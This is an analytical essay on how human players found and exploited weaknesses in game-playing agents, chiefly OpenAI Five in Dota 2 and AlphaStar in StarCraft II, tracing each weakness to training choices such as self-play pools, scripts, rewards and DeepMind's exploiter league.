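The comparison with 2017 also favours Brockman. In about 1,000 games at The International, people found several ways of beating the one-on-one bot, and one of them, leading its creeps around the map, took hardly any skill. In seven times as many games against Five, they found nothing so simple. Some of the difference probably comes from the format. One person could try an odd idea on the one-on-one bot, but trying one on Five took five people who agreed to it and could play together. Each attempt took more effort, so 7,257 games were a less thorough search for exploits than the same number of one-on-one games would have been.

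But the claim depends heavily on what "easy" means. The ten-win team's plan is easy to describe and uses only standard Dota skills, but it is probably hard to carry out, because the players had to move around alone against opponents who punished mistakes very efficiently. A group of strong players might have learned it in a few evenings, but the Arena lasted only 78 hours and nobody has reported when the team found its method. If the team found it on Sunday, other teams had only a few hours to try it.

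Before the Arena, OpenAI had asked whether anyone could exploit Five or otherwise beat it reliably. Brockman did not answer that in his statement, but by the reported figures one team could, since it beat Five ten times in a row. He did acknowledge that Five still had more to learn, and he called its scripted components a clear weakness.

His conclusion about future systems has much less support. Five out of every six Arena games were cooperative, so most players were not looking for exploits. Those who did look spent little time on it. GamesBeat reports that people played for two and a half hours on average across both modes, although one person played for nearly 30 hours. OpenAI also ended the test just as players were getting to know the agent. N0tail had said OG would need about 50 games to start winning very reliably. No team is known to have played Five that many times, but the ten-win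 team did well with what must have been far less practice than a professional team does to prepare for an important human opponent.

### Public tests in Honor of Kings

Tencent, a Chinese technology and games company, tested a similar agent against the public in many more games. The agent played Honor of Kings, a mobile game much like Dota 2, with two teams of five and three lanes. It could play 40 heroes, more than twice as many as Five. *Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ye et al., 2020) reports that the agent played 642,047 games, 88 times as many as Five did in Arena, and won 97.7%. (MOBA stands for "multiplayer online battle arena", the genre of both games.) Ye and colleagues admitted only top-ranked players, let them play repeatedly, and gave those who beat the agent an honorary title and rewards in the game.

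Humans therefore won 14,767 games, or 2.3%, about four times their share in the Arena. This doesn't show that Tencent's agent was weaker than Five, because its opponents were far better on average, had a reason to keep trying, and could practise. In separate matches over ten weeks, the agent won 40 of 42 games against professional players.

The Tencent researchers wanted to know whether their agent could counter diverse high-level strategies, and the overall win rate is not enough to show that. The 95% confidence interval is narrow, from 97.66% to 97.74%, because the agent played so many games, but it describes only the average. A loss rate of 2.3% could mean that every strong team won occasionally, or that most teams never won and a few had a method that worked nearly every time. OpenAI Five's overall record in the Arena was also excellent, and the team that won ten games shows up only when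 the wins are broken down by team.

Tencent ran an earlier public test in 2019 with an agent for one-on-one Honor of Kings. According to *Mastering Complex Control in MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), ranked players at ChinaJoy, a games fair, could win a smartphone worth $600 by beating it. The agent lost 4 of 2,100 games. The prize gave players a reason to look for tricks, but visitors to a fair have little time to find and retest them.

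*VGC-Bench* (2025), a more recent experiment with competitive Pokémon, reports that its best agent won games against a player who had qualified for the world championships. Testers found that the agent played noticeably worse in certain situations, and that strong players could adapt and beat it after enough games in a row. The researchers also trained a separate opponent to beat each of four agents. After 3 million training steps, each opponent won about 100% of its games.

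## Why OpenAI Five's training left these weaknesses

No source directly explains Five's 42 Arena losses, but its training is better documented. Berner and colleagues describe the opponents, rewards, random variations and hand-written rules that shaped Five, and the developers answered questions about them during the Arena. Comparing this record with the lost games suggests a cause for each weakness, but OpenAI made only some of these links itself.

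| Weakness | Likely source in the training | Who makes the link |
|---|---|---|
| Split-pushing, and an undefended ancient | Opponents only from Five's own history | Inference |
| Invisible heroes | Fixed purchases, and practice only against Five's own use of invisibility | Inference; Brockman says only that training could help |
| Wards in useless places | Scripted purchases and, at first, one network output for both moving and warding | OpenAI, as a theory |
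| Earthshaker's Fissure | No direct observation of the obstacle | A player, with a developer's agreement |
| Falling behind when opponents avoided fights | Rewards, and training opponents that also sought fights | OpenAI for the rewards; the rest is inference |
| Too much time spent on Roshan | A high reward for the item he drops | Inference |

The developers were often unsure of the causes too. Berner and colleagues set many details of the system for historical reasons or after preliminary tests, without fully comparing the alternatives. In the Q&A that gwern archived, one developer said that when Five failed to learn something, it was very hard to tell whether the task was hard for an AI or the humans had made a mistake.

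### Opponents from a single line

Five played 20% of its training games against older versions of itself so that it would not forget how to beat other styles of play, a failure OpenAI called strategy collapse.

The older versions came from a pool, to which OpenAI added a copy of the current network every ten training iterations. Training had run for about 220,000 iterations by April 2019, so the pool would have held some 22,000 copies if OpenAI discarded none. Each copy $i$ had a quality score $q_i$, and the chance of choosing it was proportional to $e^{q_i}$:

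$$p_i = \frac{e^{q_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{q_j}}$$

A new copy started with the highest score in the pool. If an old version beat the current one, its score stayed the same. If it lost, its score fell:

$$q_i \leftarrow q_i - \frac{0.01}{N p_i}$$

Suppose the pool holds $N = 100$ versions with equal scores. Each then has $p_i = 0.01$, so $N p_i = 1$, and a version's score drops by 0.01 when it loses a game. Its weight relative to the others becomes $e^{-0.01}$, or about 0.990. The chance of choosing it next time falls from 1% to 0.990/99.990, or about 0.99%.

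A single loss barely changes a version's score, but the effect accumulates over many games. Dividing by $p_i$ compensates for some versions playing less often than others. A version with half the average chance of being picked plays half as many games, but its score drops twice as far with each loss. On average, the score of a version that always loses drops by $0.01/N$ for every game the current agent plays against the pool, and the score of a version that wins half its games drops half as fast. If the pool in the example stayed the same for 50,000 games, the first version's score would drop by about 5 and the second's by about 2.5, so the second would appear about 12 times as often, since $e^{2.5} \approx 12$.

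This protects well against forgetting. If Five lost the ability to beat an older style, the versions that played that style would start winning and their scores would stop falling. Five would then keep playing against them until it relearned how to beat them.

Training against this pool prepares the network much less for a style that no earlier version played, because every copy in the pool is an ancestor of the current network. This would hardly matter in rock-paper-scissors, where a learner that only meets paper will discover scissors by trying one random move. But split-pushing in Dota requires the whole team to spread out and avoid fights for many minutes. Each of Five's heroes could act up to 450 times a minute, so random variation would almost never produce the whole plan, and a hero who tries half of it alone usually dies. Berner and colleagues write that, in general, the longer the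 series of actions that leads to a reward, and the more harmful any deviation from it, the less likely an agent is to learn it.

If Five's ancestors rarely split-pushed, Five had little practice defending against it, which would help explain the ten straight wins against it in the Arena. OpenAI has not published how often split-pushing happened in training, and some of the developers' remarks suggest it may not have been rare. One said that Five's strategies were far more varied than a push by all five heroes. When a player asked whether small training steps could ever take Five from group pushes to split-pushing, another developer replied that nobody could measure how far apart the two strategies were for the network, so the change need not be large. Five had also learned to move heroes between lanes early in the game more easily than the developers expected, even though this lowers its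 reward at first.

So the pool may well have contained some split-pushing, but probably no version that split-pushed well enough to keep beating Five, because the scoring rule would have kept selecting that version as an opponent until Five learned to beat it.

The developers described one effect of Five playing only against itself. Five coordinated so well in fights that its five-hero pushes were more dangerous than those of human teams, but its training opponents defended just as well as it attacked. It therefore greatly underestimated how well such a push would work against people. No human is known to have exploited this, but it shows that Five's judgement was fitted to opponents like itself.

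### What the randomisation covered

OpenAI tried to make self-play less narrow with domain randomisation, the random variation of training conditions that it had already used for the one-on-one bot. It now varied five things:

| What varied | How | What this was meant to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Random changes to each hero's level, gold, speed, armour and other attributes | Repetitive games in which the agent settles into narrow habits |
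| Lanes | A random subset of lanes for each hero, with a penalty for leaving them | All five heroes staying together in one lane |
| Roshan's health | Any value from zero to full | Learning early that Roshan is too dangerous and never going near him again |
| Line-ups | Random teams from the hero pool | Poor play against combinations that humans might pick, and settling on one style too soon |
| Items | Random additions, removals and swaps in each hero's standard purchases | Surprises from human purchases, like Pajkatt's wand |

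The lane assignments came closest to the problem that the Arena exposed. At one stage the developers noticed that the agents tended to stay together in a single lane and fight whatever they met there. This brought quick rewards but gave up the resources in the other two lanes. OpenAI began assigning heroes to lanes and took 0.15 points of reward from a hero for each second it spent outside them. The penalty ended at a randomly chosen time in each game (OpenAI, 2018). A win earned each hero 5 points, so before OpenAI's other adjustments to the rewards, about half a minute in the wrong lane cancelled out the reward for a win.

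Berner and colleagues later compared training with and without lane assignments and found little benefit. They rated the agents by their results against other agents, so the comparison could not show whether lane assignments helped against humans who split up. The penalty spread the heroes out but did not teach them to refuse fights or attack buildings alone, the tactics the ten-win team used.

Randomisation changed the circumstances of a game but not the opponent's policy. A hero who started with extra gold or an odd item was still controlled by Five's network. The ten-win team, for example, attacked the ancient with items that do extra damage to buildings. OpenAI drew its random additions from what people usually buy for each hero, the only human data in the system, so Five had probably faced some of these items in training, but probably not a team that planned its whole game around them.

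The same applies to the line-ups. With 17 heroes in the pool and five on each team, any given hero was on the opposing side in 29% of games. OpenAI Five therefore played very many games against Riki, who can turn invisible, and against Earthshaker. But it faced them only as it played them itself, and Berner and colleagues note that humans play Riki very differently.

### Fixed purchases and invisible heroes

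Hand-written scripts controlled four parts of Five's behaviour: the order in which heroes improved their spells, the items they bought, the items they kept ready for use, and the courier. At the start, the network controlled only a few actions, and OpenAI handed over more over time. Each handover took engineering work and could go wrong. For example, the network might quickly learn never to use a new action, and so never find out when it helped. Once Five was beating the best humans, OpenAI saw no reason to replace the remaining scripts.

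The purchasing script divided items into consumables, which a hero uses up, and everything else. It kept a set of consumables in stock, replacing each one a hero used, until a certain time in the game. For the other items, it followed a fixed list for each hero. One developer said the bots had some influence on which list they got, but the lists were mostly set in advance.

Dust and sentry wards, the cheap items that reveal invisible heroes, are consumables. A human team that keeps losing buildings to hidden attackers buys more of them, and someone carries them for the rest of the game. Five could not do this, even if its network detected the threat, because a script bought its consumables. Berner and colleagues do not list the consumables that the script bought or say when it stopped buying them. If it bought dust and sentry wards at all, Five would have had no new ones late in the game,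 when a team that avoids fights is most likely to attack the ancient. The link between the script and Five's weakness against invisible heroes is an inference.

In a tweet that ONE Esports quotes, Greg Brockman called the scripted components a clear weakness "that won't change with training", but just a handicap. He said many other aspects of the game, such as invisibility, were "learnable".

Training could have taught Five to keep a hero at home when an enemy disappeared from the map, or to group up near threatened buildings. It could not have taught Five to buy dust, because its purchases were fixed. There is also some reason to doubt that training alone would have been enough to counter invisibility. OpenAI lifted its ban on invisibility for the matches of August 2018. PC Gamer's *How the OpenAI Five tore apart a team of Dota 2 pros* describes a game, apparently from 5 August, in which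 the humans escaped several times by turning invisible and met little resistance. It adds that OpenAI knew about the weakness and was working on it. Eight months later, after several times as much training, invisibility still worked for the best team in the Arena. Either countering it is much harder to learn than most of the game, or the fixed purchases stood in the way.

OpenAI tried to replace some of the scripts. According to the developers' Q&A, an experiment in which Five learned what to buy gave promising results, but OpenAI ran out of time to finish it before the match against OG. Five also learned to choose which items to keep ready for use about as well as the script did, but OpenAI removed this ability before the match because training had become unstable and the new action was one suspected cause.

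Scripts could also distort the behavior that Five learned. Wards are items that players place on the map to see the surrounding area. A script decided when Five bought them, and the network decided where to put them. Players noticed Five dropping four wards on the same spot, and one developer's theory was that it did this to free space for more valuable items. The network's design caused another problem, because at first a single output chose both where to move and where to place a ward. OpenAI found that Five often dropped wards in the direction it seemed to be walking, and gave warding its own output. Warding still proved harder to learn than the developers had expected. Five's warding gives some support to N0tail's earlier view that its handling of vision could be exploited.

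### Fissure and what Five could not see

Earthshaker's spell Fissure raises a ridge of rock that blocks movement for a few seconds. Berner and colleagues say that Five had trouble with the ridge's geometry and therefore rated Earthshaker lower than human players do. PC Gamer describes a bot that stood still while the humans killed it after Fissure had cut off its escape route.

Five received about 16,000 numbers describing the game instead of the screen image, and it could not perceive anything OpenAI left out of them. A player in the Q&A pointed out that the bots could only locate a Fissure by walking into it. One of the developers agreed, and said that in any engineering effort the team would forget to include some observations. Another said the team took a long time to notice that Five could not see or attack a homing missile fired by the hero Gyrocopter.

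Training can partly make up for such a gap. OpenAI's 2018 post describes how Five behaved before its observations included shrapnel, a spell that damages everyone in an area of ground. Five learned to walk out of the area, because it could see its health falling, but it did not learn to avoid walking in. With Fissure, it could learn to react once it was stuck, but planning around the ridge beforehand would be harder. Practice against copies of itself would also have taught Five little about skilled use of Fissure, since both sides had the same trouble with it.

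### Rewards and the habit of fighting

An agent makes tens of thousands of decisions in a game of Dota but gets only one result, so OpenAI added smaller rewards for things that good players generally want. The developers chose these rewards at the start of the project, based on their knowledge of the game, and Berner and colleagues say that they made only minor changes later. OpenAI then subtracted the opposing team's average reward from each hero's reward, so losing a tower reduced a hero's reward by as much as destroying one increased it.

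Berner and colleagues think these rewards probably influenced Five's style. They don't say why it initially preferred team fights to gathering resources, but self-play is a plausible reason. When both teams look for fights, neither falls behind by doing so. Looking for fights hurts a team only against an opponent that avoids them, and such opponents were rare in training if most versions of Five shared the habit.

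The smaller rewards are probably not the whole explanation. In a separate experiment, OpenAI trained an agent only on wins and losses. It learned more slowly but eventually beat a hand-written bot consistently. It was weak early in games and coordinated its fights better towards the end, so an agent can learn to fight as a group without any reward for kills or gold.

Another likely factor is the time horizon used in training. OpenAI discounted future rewards, and over the ten months it reduced the discount so that the horizon grew from 60 seconds to 840. With a 60-second horizon, a reward five minutes away counts for $e^{-5}$ of its value, or 0.7%. With an 840-second horizon, it counts for 70%. An early version therefore had almost no reason to save up for a fight five minutes later. In OpenAI's tests, a skilled agent improved when training continued with a longer horizon.

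By 2019 Five had begun to avoid fights and collect resources when it was behind, according to Berner and colleagues. After the OG match, gwern asked whether it still played badly when behind, since OG had not put it under enough pressure to show this. The Arena games suggest that the problem was smaller but still there, because the best human plan still relied on avoiding fights.

The rewards may also explain why Five spent so long on Roshan in 2018. Taking the aegis, the reviving item that Roshan drops, earned each hero 5 points, and destroying an outermost tower earned 2.25, so one aegis was worth more than two outer towers. Five lost two towers to Big God while fighting Roshan, which may have been a good trade by those values. The published values may differ from those used in August 2018, and OpenAI has not offered this explanation.

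A likely explanation for the undefended ancient is that Five had learned what a dangerous attack looks like from games in which it was the attacker, and a few heroes with the right items did not match that pattern. The rewards do not explain the mistake, because they gave Five a strong incentive to defend. OpenAI multiplied every reward except the one for winning or losing by 0.6 for each ten minutes of play. After 40 minutes, destroying a barracks, a building inside the enemy base, earned 0.78 points instead of 6, while a win still earned 5 and a loss still subtracted 5.

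### Would more training have helped?

OpenAI thought the system had mainly lacked scale, and in the post announcing the Arena it attributed the improvement since The International to extra training compute. Over this period, OpenAI Five fell behind less often but remained weak against invisible heroes.

OpenAI mainly measured progress by scoring each new version with the TrueSkill rating system, based on games against a fixed set of 83 agents, most of them from Five's own training history. If none of those agents could use invisibility or split-pushing as well as a human, the rating could keep rising while Five stayed weak against those tactics.

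Rerun, the agent that beat Five in over 98% of games, is the best evidence on what further training would have done. OpenAI had changed Five's network and the game's rules more than twenty times during training, each time carrying over the learned parameters with a method it called surgery. To check how well this had worked, it trained Rerun from scratch on the final versions of both. Berner and colleagues give the start as 18 May 2019 and the end as both 12 June and 12 July, but they also say the run took two months, which fits July.

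Rerun, a fresh start that used the lessons already learned, became much stronger than Five with about a fifth of the compute. It used about 150 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations per second for a day, while Five had used about 770 by the OG match. OpenAI stopped Rerun once it had passed Five, but believed it would have kept improving. Five had levelled off at a lower standard, so more of the same training might have helped it only a little.

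Strength against Five is very little evidence of low exploitability, because a policy's exploitability depends on the opponent that does best against it, and Five is only one opponent. Five's average result against Rerun was at most −0.96. The best response to Rerun must do at least as well as Five did, but that adds no information, since a best response never averages below 0 in a game with equal sides. If the ten-win team's plan would have won 90% of its games against both agents, each would have an exploitability of at least 0.8, even though Rerun would still beat Five 98% of the time.

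The April version of OpenAI Five almost never lost to the August version, but it lost ten games in a row to one team in the Arena.

There is reason to expect that Rerun shared many of Five's weaknesses. It trained in the final version of the same system, again with 20% of its games against its own past versions. When OpenAI ran successive versions of Rerun on a recording of the first OG game, their estimates of who would win moved towards Five's. Two separate training runs thus produced similar estimates for an ordinary game, but this doesn't show how either would have handled a strange one. However, Rerun was a much better player and might have punished lone heroes so quickly that few people could have carried out the plan.

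Rerun may even have had less varied practice than Five in one respect. The Divine Rapier is a valuable item that its owner drops on dying and an enemy can pick up. Five had learned to play with it, but in the new run the agents got worse once they began using it, possibly because rewards became too unpredictable. When OpenAI repeated the experiment with the Rapier banned, the agents' rating kept rising. Berner and colleagues do not make clear whether the Rapier was banned in the final Rerun. If it was, Rerun could have beaten Five easily while knowing less about one part of the game.

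Only games between Rerun and people could have settled the matter, and there is no record of any. Berner and colleagues' list of major matches ends with OG on 13 April, and the Arena closed four weeks before Rerun began training. OpenAI had already retired Five from competition. It could also have trained a new opponent solely to beat a frozen copy of Rerun. DeepMind did something similar during AlphaStar's training.

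## MaNa's live win over AlphaStar in January 2019

The AlphaStar agents that first played professionals were trained in what DeepMind called a league, a growing population of agents that played one another for 14 days. DeepMind started with networks that had imitated human games, then repeatedly branched off new agents and kept frozen copies of the old ones as opponents. It also gave the agents different goals, such as beating a single rival or earning extra reward for building a particular unit. The exploiter agents that DeepMind (2019) described that October were a later addition.

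The league had no single best agent, so DeepMind looked for the best mix. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that always plays the same move is easy to beat, but an opponent who is equally likely to face any of three such agents, one for each move, and doesn't know which, gains nothing on average. DeepMind calculated the least exploitable mix of league agents, known as the Nash distribution, and drew the professionals' opponents from it without using the same agent twice. The calculation covered only strategies that existed in the league, so a human with a different strategy could still beat the mix.

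The first games took place in private, on a single map, with both sides playing Protoss, one of the three races. *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (Korzekwa, 2019) gives the dates. The first opponent, Dario "TLO" Wünsch, was a professional who normally played Zerg. The second, Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, was a Protoss specialist whom DeepMind counted among the ten strongest in the world. DeepMind kept the results secret until 24 January 2019, when it showed replays at an event in London (Synced, 2019). It then had MaNa play a new agent live.

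| Date | Opponent | Agents | View of the map | AlphaStar's wins–losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 Dec 2018 | TLO | A different one each game | Whole map at once | 5–0 |
| 19 Dec 2018 | MaNa | A different one each game | Whole map at once | 5–0 |
| 24 Jan 2019 | MaNa | One new agent | Through a camera | 0–1 |

The December agents received a list of every unit visible to their side anywhere on the map, which is like playing with the view zoomed all the way out. Enemy units outside the sight of the agents' own units stayed hidden. The January agent had to move a camera around the map, as human players do. It received information only about what was on its screen and could give orders only there.

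### How strong the December agents were

AlphaStar averaged about 280 actions a minute in December, compared with 390 for MaNa, and took an average of 350 milliseconds to react. DeepMind concluded that AlphaStar had won through better decisions rather than speed. But averages are a poor measure of speed in battle, where it matters most.

Korzekwa looked at what the players did during their busiest five seconds. In the second game, MaNa peaked at 615 actions a minute and AlphaStar at 495. MaNa reached his peak early by switching between groups of units without giving them new orders, while AlphaStar reached its peak in the battle that probably decided the game. In each of its five wins over MaNa, AlphaStar reached almost 500 actions a minute or more during a fight. In 15 games between human professionals, combat peaks were usually between 200 and 350, and Korzekwa could not confidently put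 any above 450. AlphaStar also never misclicked. He thought this advantage was large enough to have substantially influenced the match.

DeepMind also argued that an agent using the camera had an internal rating of over 7,000, almost as high as that of an agent with the full view. This rating came from games against other AlphaStar agents, which could all act quickly and precisely, so it can't measure how much speed helped against a human.

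MaNa thought that unit control had decided the December games. Answering questions online the day after the broadcast, he said that AlphaStar won whenever the two armies were about the same size, and that there had been few crucial decisions. In the fourth game he had an army of Immortals, slow, armoured units that normally beat the lighter, more mobile Stalkers. AlphaStar's Stalkers won anyway by attacking from three sides at once, with each group under precise control. The December results probably overstate how well the agents planned and adapted, because an agent that wins most of its fights can get away with poor judgement elsewhere.

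### The live game

In the live game, MaNa built more workers than professionals usually do, an idea he had taken from AlphaStar. He said afterwards that it had worked well in this game, but that he needed to test it more before he could tell whether it was the right approach.

AlphaStar opened well, raiding MaNa's workers with Oracles, fast aircraft that attack ground units. PCGamesN reports that AlphaStar had an early lead, and one viewer who reviewed the game counted three AlphaStar bases to MaNa's two at about eight minutes.

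MaNa then loaded Immortals onto a Warp Prism, a flying transport, and landed them inside AlphaStar's base, a move players call a drop. AlphaStar's whole army returned to defend. MaNa picked up his Immortals and flew out of sight, and the army moved off again. He repeated this several times, and the army came back each time.

AlphaStar had at least two ways to stop the drops. Stalkers can shoot at aircraft, so leaving a few at home would have made each landing dangerous. AlphaStar could also have built a Phoenix, which attacks other aircraft and is fast enough to chase a transport. It already had the building that produces both Phoenixes and Oracles, but viewers noticed that it ordered another Oracle, which cannot attack aircraft.

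AlphaStar did not use its larger army to attack MaNa's base. MaNa built up a force of Immortals and researched weapon upgrades, while AlphaStar researched none and kept relying on Stalkers, and then he attacked. In a discussion that gwern ran during the broadcast, people recalled the commentators asking where AlphaStar's units were, and gwern thought a whole group of them had gone past MaNa's army without doing anything. MaNa won the battle and the game.

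### Why AlphaStar kept turning back

Bringing its army home was a reasonable way for AlphaStar to drive off a single Immortal drop, but it worked badly against a series of drops. MaNa lost very little on each flight as long as the transport got away, while AlphaStar couldn't use its entire army elsewhere until the army had come home and gone out again. MaNa could keep delaying AlphaStar this way until he had the army he wanted.

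MaNa could exploit the mistake because it was predictable. AlphaStar had the bigger army, and MaNa's Immortals could not defend his own base while they were in the air. If AlphaStar had sometimes ignored the drop and attacked, each drop would have been a serious risk. Since it always returned to defend, he knew where its army would be.

AlphaStar's frozen parameters don't fully explain why it repeated itself. It drew its actions from probabilities, and its network could retain information from earlier in the game, so it could in principle have treated the fourth drop differently from the first. But most of the agents were rewarded only for winning, so training would have discouraged the habit only if it had lost them games. That required opponents who repeatedly dropped units, left and came back. Korzekwa notes that without seeing the league's games, it is hard to know whether any agent had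 learned to do this. If few had, the habit would rarely have lost AlphaStar games in training.

A human player can realize mid-game that an opponent is wasting his time, even if he has never lost to the trick before. Oriol Vinyals, who led the project, said after the match that he would like AlphaStar to adapt to new opponents instead of playing with frozen parameters.

### Was it the camera?

David Silver, another of the project's leaders, said that MaNa "seemed to find and exploit a weakness", but that it was hard to tell whether the weakness came from the camera, shorter training, different opponents or something else. Korzekwa considered three explanations: the agent could not cope with the camera, it had trained too little, or AlphaStar had always had such flaws and MaNa had found one. He suspected the first two mattered most.

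The new agent seemed worse than the earlier ones at handling events on opposite sides of the map and less likely to split its forces, as one would expect if the camera was the problem. To defend at home with a few Stalkers while attacking with the rest, it would have had to keep switching its view between the two places and remember what was happening in the one it could not see.

On the other hand, AlphaStar clearly noticed the drops, because its army responded every time. Its mistake was how much of the army it sent. Ferenc Huszár, a machine learning researcher quoted by Packt Hub (2019), called the game an example of AlphaStar's exploitability and had a gut feeling that the camera was not the main reason. TLO said the agents had more trouble with multitasking than he expected and would often pull back a large part of their army to deal with a small raid. He was speaking of all eleven agents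 the two players had seen, ten of which had the full view of the map. The live game may have influenced his remark, but it suggests that the agents had this habit before the camera was introduced.

The camera agent's short training is a weaker explanation for its loss than it looks. The agent had trained for seven days, which Korzekwa says is as long as the agents that played TLO, and those agents lost 94% of their training games against the ones that later beat MaNa. But the first agents in the league started out against weak opponents, while the camera agent trained from the start against a league that was already strong. Judging by its internal rating, it seems to have been close in strength to the agents that had beaten MaNa in December. More training could still have helped if it had included opponents who used drops in this way.

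Alongside the camera agent, DeepMind trained another new agent with the full view, also for seven days. A game between MaNa and the full-view agent could have separated these explanations, but there is no record of one. If his drops had worked equally well against that agent, the camera could not have been the cause.

### Was it MaNa, or the choice of agent?

MaNa had also learned a lot from losing in December, and he had five weeks to think about it before the January match. In December he saw AlphaStar making many basic units early and assumed an all-out attack was coming, as it would be from a human. He defended too heavily and neglected his economy. He realised only afterwards that AlphaStar never fully committed to an attack and always kept an economy to fall back on. He said its biggest advantage had been his lack of information about it.

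MaNa had little chance to study any one agent's habits in the December games because he never played the same one twice. He could learn only what the agents had in common, such as their tendency to stick with basic units. TLO said that when he and MaNa watched all ten replays, the agents' choice of units still looked like a weakness.

In the live game, MaNa also faced a single new agent, with no varied set of agents to draw from. He had faced a single agent in each December game too, so this difference matters less than it might seem. A mix of agents protects against an opponent who prepares for one of them, but offers no protection once a game begins. Unlike in rock-paper-scissors, where the game is over by the time a player learns which agent he faced, a StarCraft player learns this with most of the game left to play. MaNa noticed AlphaStar's army turning back early enough to exploit it.

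The choice of agent may still have mattered in another way. DeepMind had hundreds of agents in December, but it had trained only one with the camera for comparison. One viewer pointed out that some of the December agents often built Phoenixes. Such an agent might have shot down the transport simply because it happened to have Phoenixes.

### Did the drop decide the game?

A participant in *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* (2019), a thread on the StarCraft site TL.net, reported that MaNa had said in a video that the Immortal drop did not win him the match. The participant did not quote MaNa or give his reasons.

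MaNa's written answers from the day after the broadcast partly support the report. Asked for the worst part of AlphaStar's play, he named its "stubbornness to tech up", meaning its refusal to develop more advanced units. He said it had been so convinced it could win with basic units that it barely made anything else, and that this did not work in the live game. PCGamesN's account does not mention the drop either, and attributes the loss to mistakes in mid-game fights.

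I think both accounts can be right. MaNa won the last battle because Immortals beat Stalkers that aren't exceptionally well controlled, and AlphaStar would have been vulnerable to that with or without the drops. But he needed several minutes to build that army while AlphaStar was ahead, and the drops gave him that time. Without them, his survival would have depended on whether AlphaStar attacked and how well he defended.

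Another participant in the TL.net thread listed blunders AlphaStar had made in games it won in December. In the fourth game, it lost an important building to three Dark Templars, which are invisible, and did not replace it or build the cannons that would have revealed them. The participant guessed that MaNa would win every game after a little practice if he stopped taking close fights that depended on precise control. This fits MaNa's view that control had won AlphaStar the December games.

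### What one game can support

MaNa's win exploited an error by AlphaStar, which marched its whole army back and forth several times in response to the same transport. Competent players leave some defenders at home once they have seen a drop, and few would respond as AlphaStar did.

The evidence on the repetition test is mixed. The trick worked several times within one game, so the first retreat is unlikely to have been a random slip. But MaNa never played this agent again, so it is unknown whether the trick would have won him another game. The copying test could not be applied because nobody else played this agent. Korzekwa saw similar flaws in later public games, though those were against different agents.

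MaNa's win alone does not set a useful lower bound on this agent's exploitability. At 95% confidence, one win in one game shows only that his chance of beating it was at least 5%.

MaNa could have won without an exploit. A player with a 45% chance in each game would lose five in a row about once in 20 tries, so his five losses in December do not prove that he was far behind. Even if his chance was only 25%, one win in a sixth game would not be surprising. The case for an exploit therefore rests on what happened during the game. AlphaStar made the same avoidable mistake each time MaNa prompted it, and he gained from it. This was probably an exploit, but nobody knows how often it would have won.

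Ten more games against the same agent would have answered most of these questions. If MaNa had won all ten with the drop, his true win rate would have been at least 74%, by the calculation used for the ten-win team in the Arena. DeepMind wrote after the match that it hoped to test a fully trained version of the camera agent soon. AlphaStar next played people in July 2019, anonymously.

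## How AlphaStar was trained to find its own weaknesses

MaNa could keep drawing AlphaStar's army back to its base, probably because the agent had met few opponents in training who used drops that way. After that game, DeepMind rebuilt its league so that most of the agents in it were trained only to find weaknesses in the others. Vinyals and colleagues report that the new league covered all three races instead of only Protoss, ran automatically, and started from networks that had only imitated people, not from the agents of earlier experiments.

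DeepMind compares the idea to the way people practise. A StarCraft player who wants to improve may ask a friend to play one particular strategy against him. The friend is trying to show him where he goes wrong, not to beat every possible opponent.

### Starting from human games

DeepMind first trained one network for each race to predict each action that human players took in 971,000 replays from the top 22% of the ladder. It then trained the networks further on 16,000 games won by players rated above 6,200. These networks already played better than 84% of ranked players.

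The network received the state of the game and a summary, called $z$, of the strategy that the human had followed. This listed the first 20 buildings and units the player made, and which units, buildings and upgrades appeared during the game. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, DeepMind often gave a main agent a $z$ from a human game and some extra reward for following it. DeepMind also penalised agents when their action probabilities moved away from those of the human-trained network.

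These measures kept unusual strategies in use during training. Vinyals and colleagues give the example of an agent that has learned to fight well with ground units. If it tries building aircraft, it uses them badly at first and loses more often, so training discourages aircraft before the agent has learned to use them well. OpenAI Five, which used almost no human data, probably had the same difficulty with split-pushing.

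### Who plays whom

DeepMind trained 12 agents side by side for 44 days and regularly saved frozen copies of them, almost 900 in all. The copies stayed in the league as opponents.

| | Main agents | Main exploiters | League exploiters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 3 (one per race) | 3 (one per race) | 6 (two per race) |
| Opponents | 35% current main agents; 50% all frozen copies; 15% past main exploiters and old main agents they can no longer beat | Current main agents, with some games against older copies of them while winning under 20% | All frozen copies |
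| When a copy joins the league | Every 2 billion steps | After beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | After beating the whole league in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps |
| Return to the human-trained network | Never | After every copy | After a copy, with 25% probability |

Only the main agents had to be good at StarCraft in general, and only they later played against people. A main exploiter had to beat only three opponents, the current main agents. It could do so with a strategy that would lose to almost anyone else, like a rock-paper-scissors player who always chooses paper against a bot that plays rock too often. League exploiters looked for strategies that no agent in the league could beat, including older main agents and other exploiters.

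Resetting the exploiters kept them from spending the whole run on variations of one trick. Each agent trained on about 50,000 steps a second, so the 4 billion steps between resets took about 22 hours. Each main exploiter therefore returned to human-like play roughly once a day and had time to search for weaknesses nearly 50 times during the run.

In principle this league could have found MaNa's trick. The human-trained networks could build every unit, including the transport he used. If dropping units and flying away won games against a main agent, training would have pushed a main exploiter to do it more. DeepMind would have saved a copy of that exploiter, and the main agent would have kept playing against it until it learned to leave some defenders at its base. But the exploiter would have had to find the trick within a day, through small improvements to the way people usually play.

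Nine of the 12 agents were exploiters, each trained on as much hardware as a main agent. DeepMind therefore used three quarters of its training hardware to search for weaknesses with agents it never meant to play against people.

### Prioritised fictitious self-play

An older method, fictitious self-play, draws opponents from all past versions with equal probability. In theory it converges to an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. In practice it wastes many games on opponents that the agent beats almost every time, so DeepMind weighted the draw by difficulty and called the result prioritised fictitious self-play. An agent $A$ meets a frozen opponent $B$ with probability

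$$P(B) = \frac{f(\Pr[A \text{ beats } B])}{\sum_{C} f(\Pr[A \text{ beats } C])}$$

where the sum runs over all the candidate opponents $C$. The usual weighting function was

$$f_{\text{hard}}(x) = (1 - x)^p$$

where $x$ is the agent's win rate against the opponent, and a larger $p$ concentrates the games on the hardest opponents.

If $p = 2$ and the agent beats one of two possible opponents 90% of the time, that opponent gets a weight of $0.1^2 = 0.01$. If the agent beats the other 50% of the time, that one gets a weight of $0.5^2 = 0.25$. The agent therefore meets the harder opponent in $0.25/0.26$, or about 96%, of its games.

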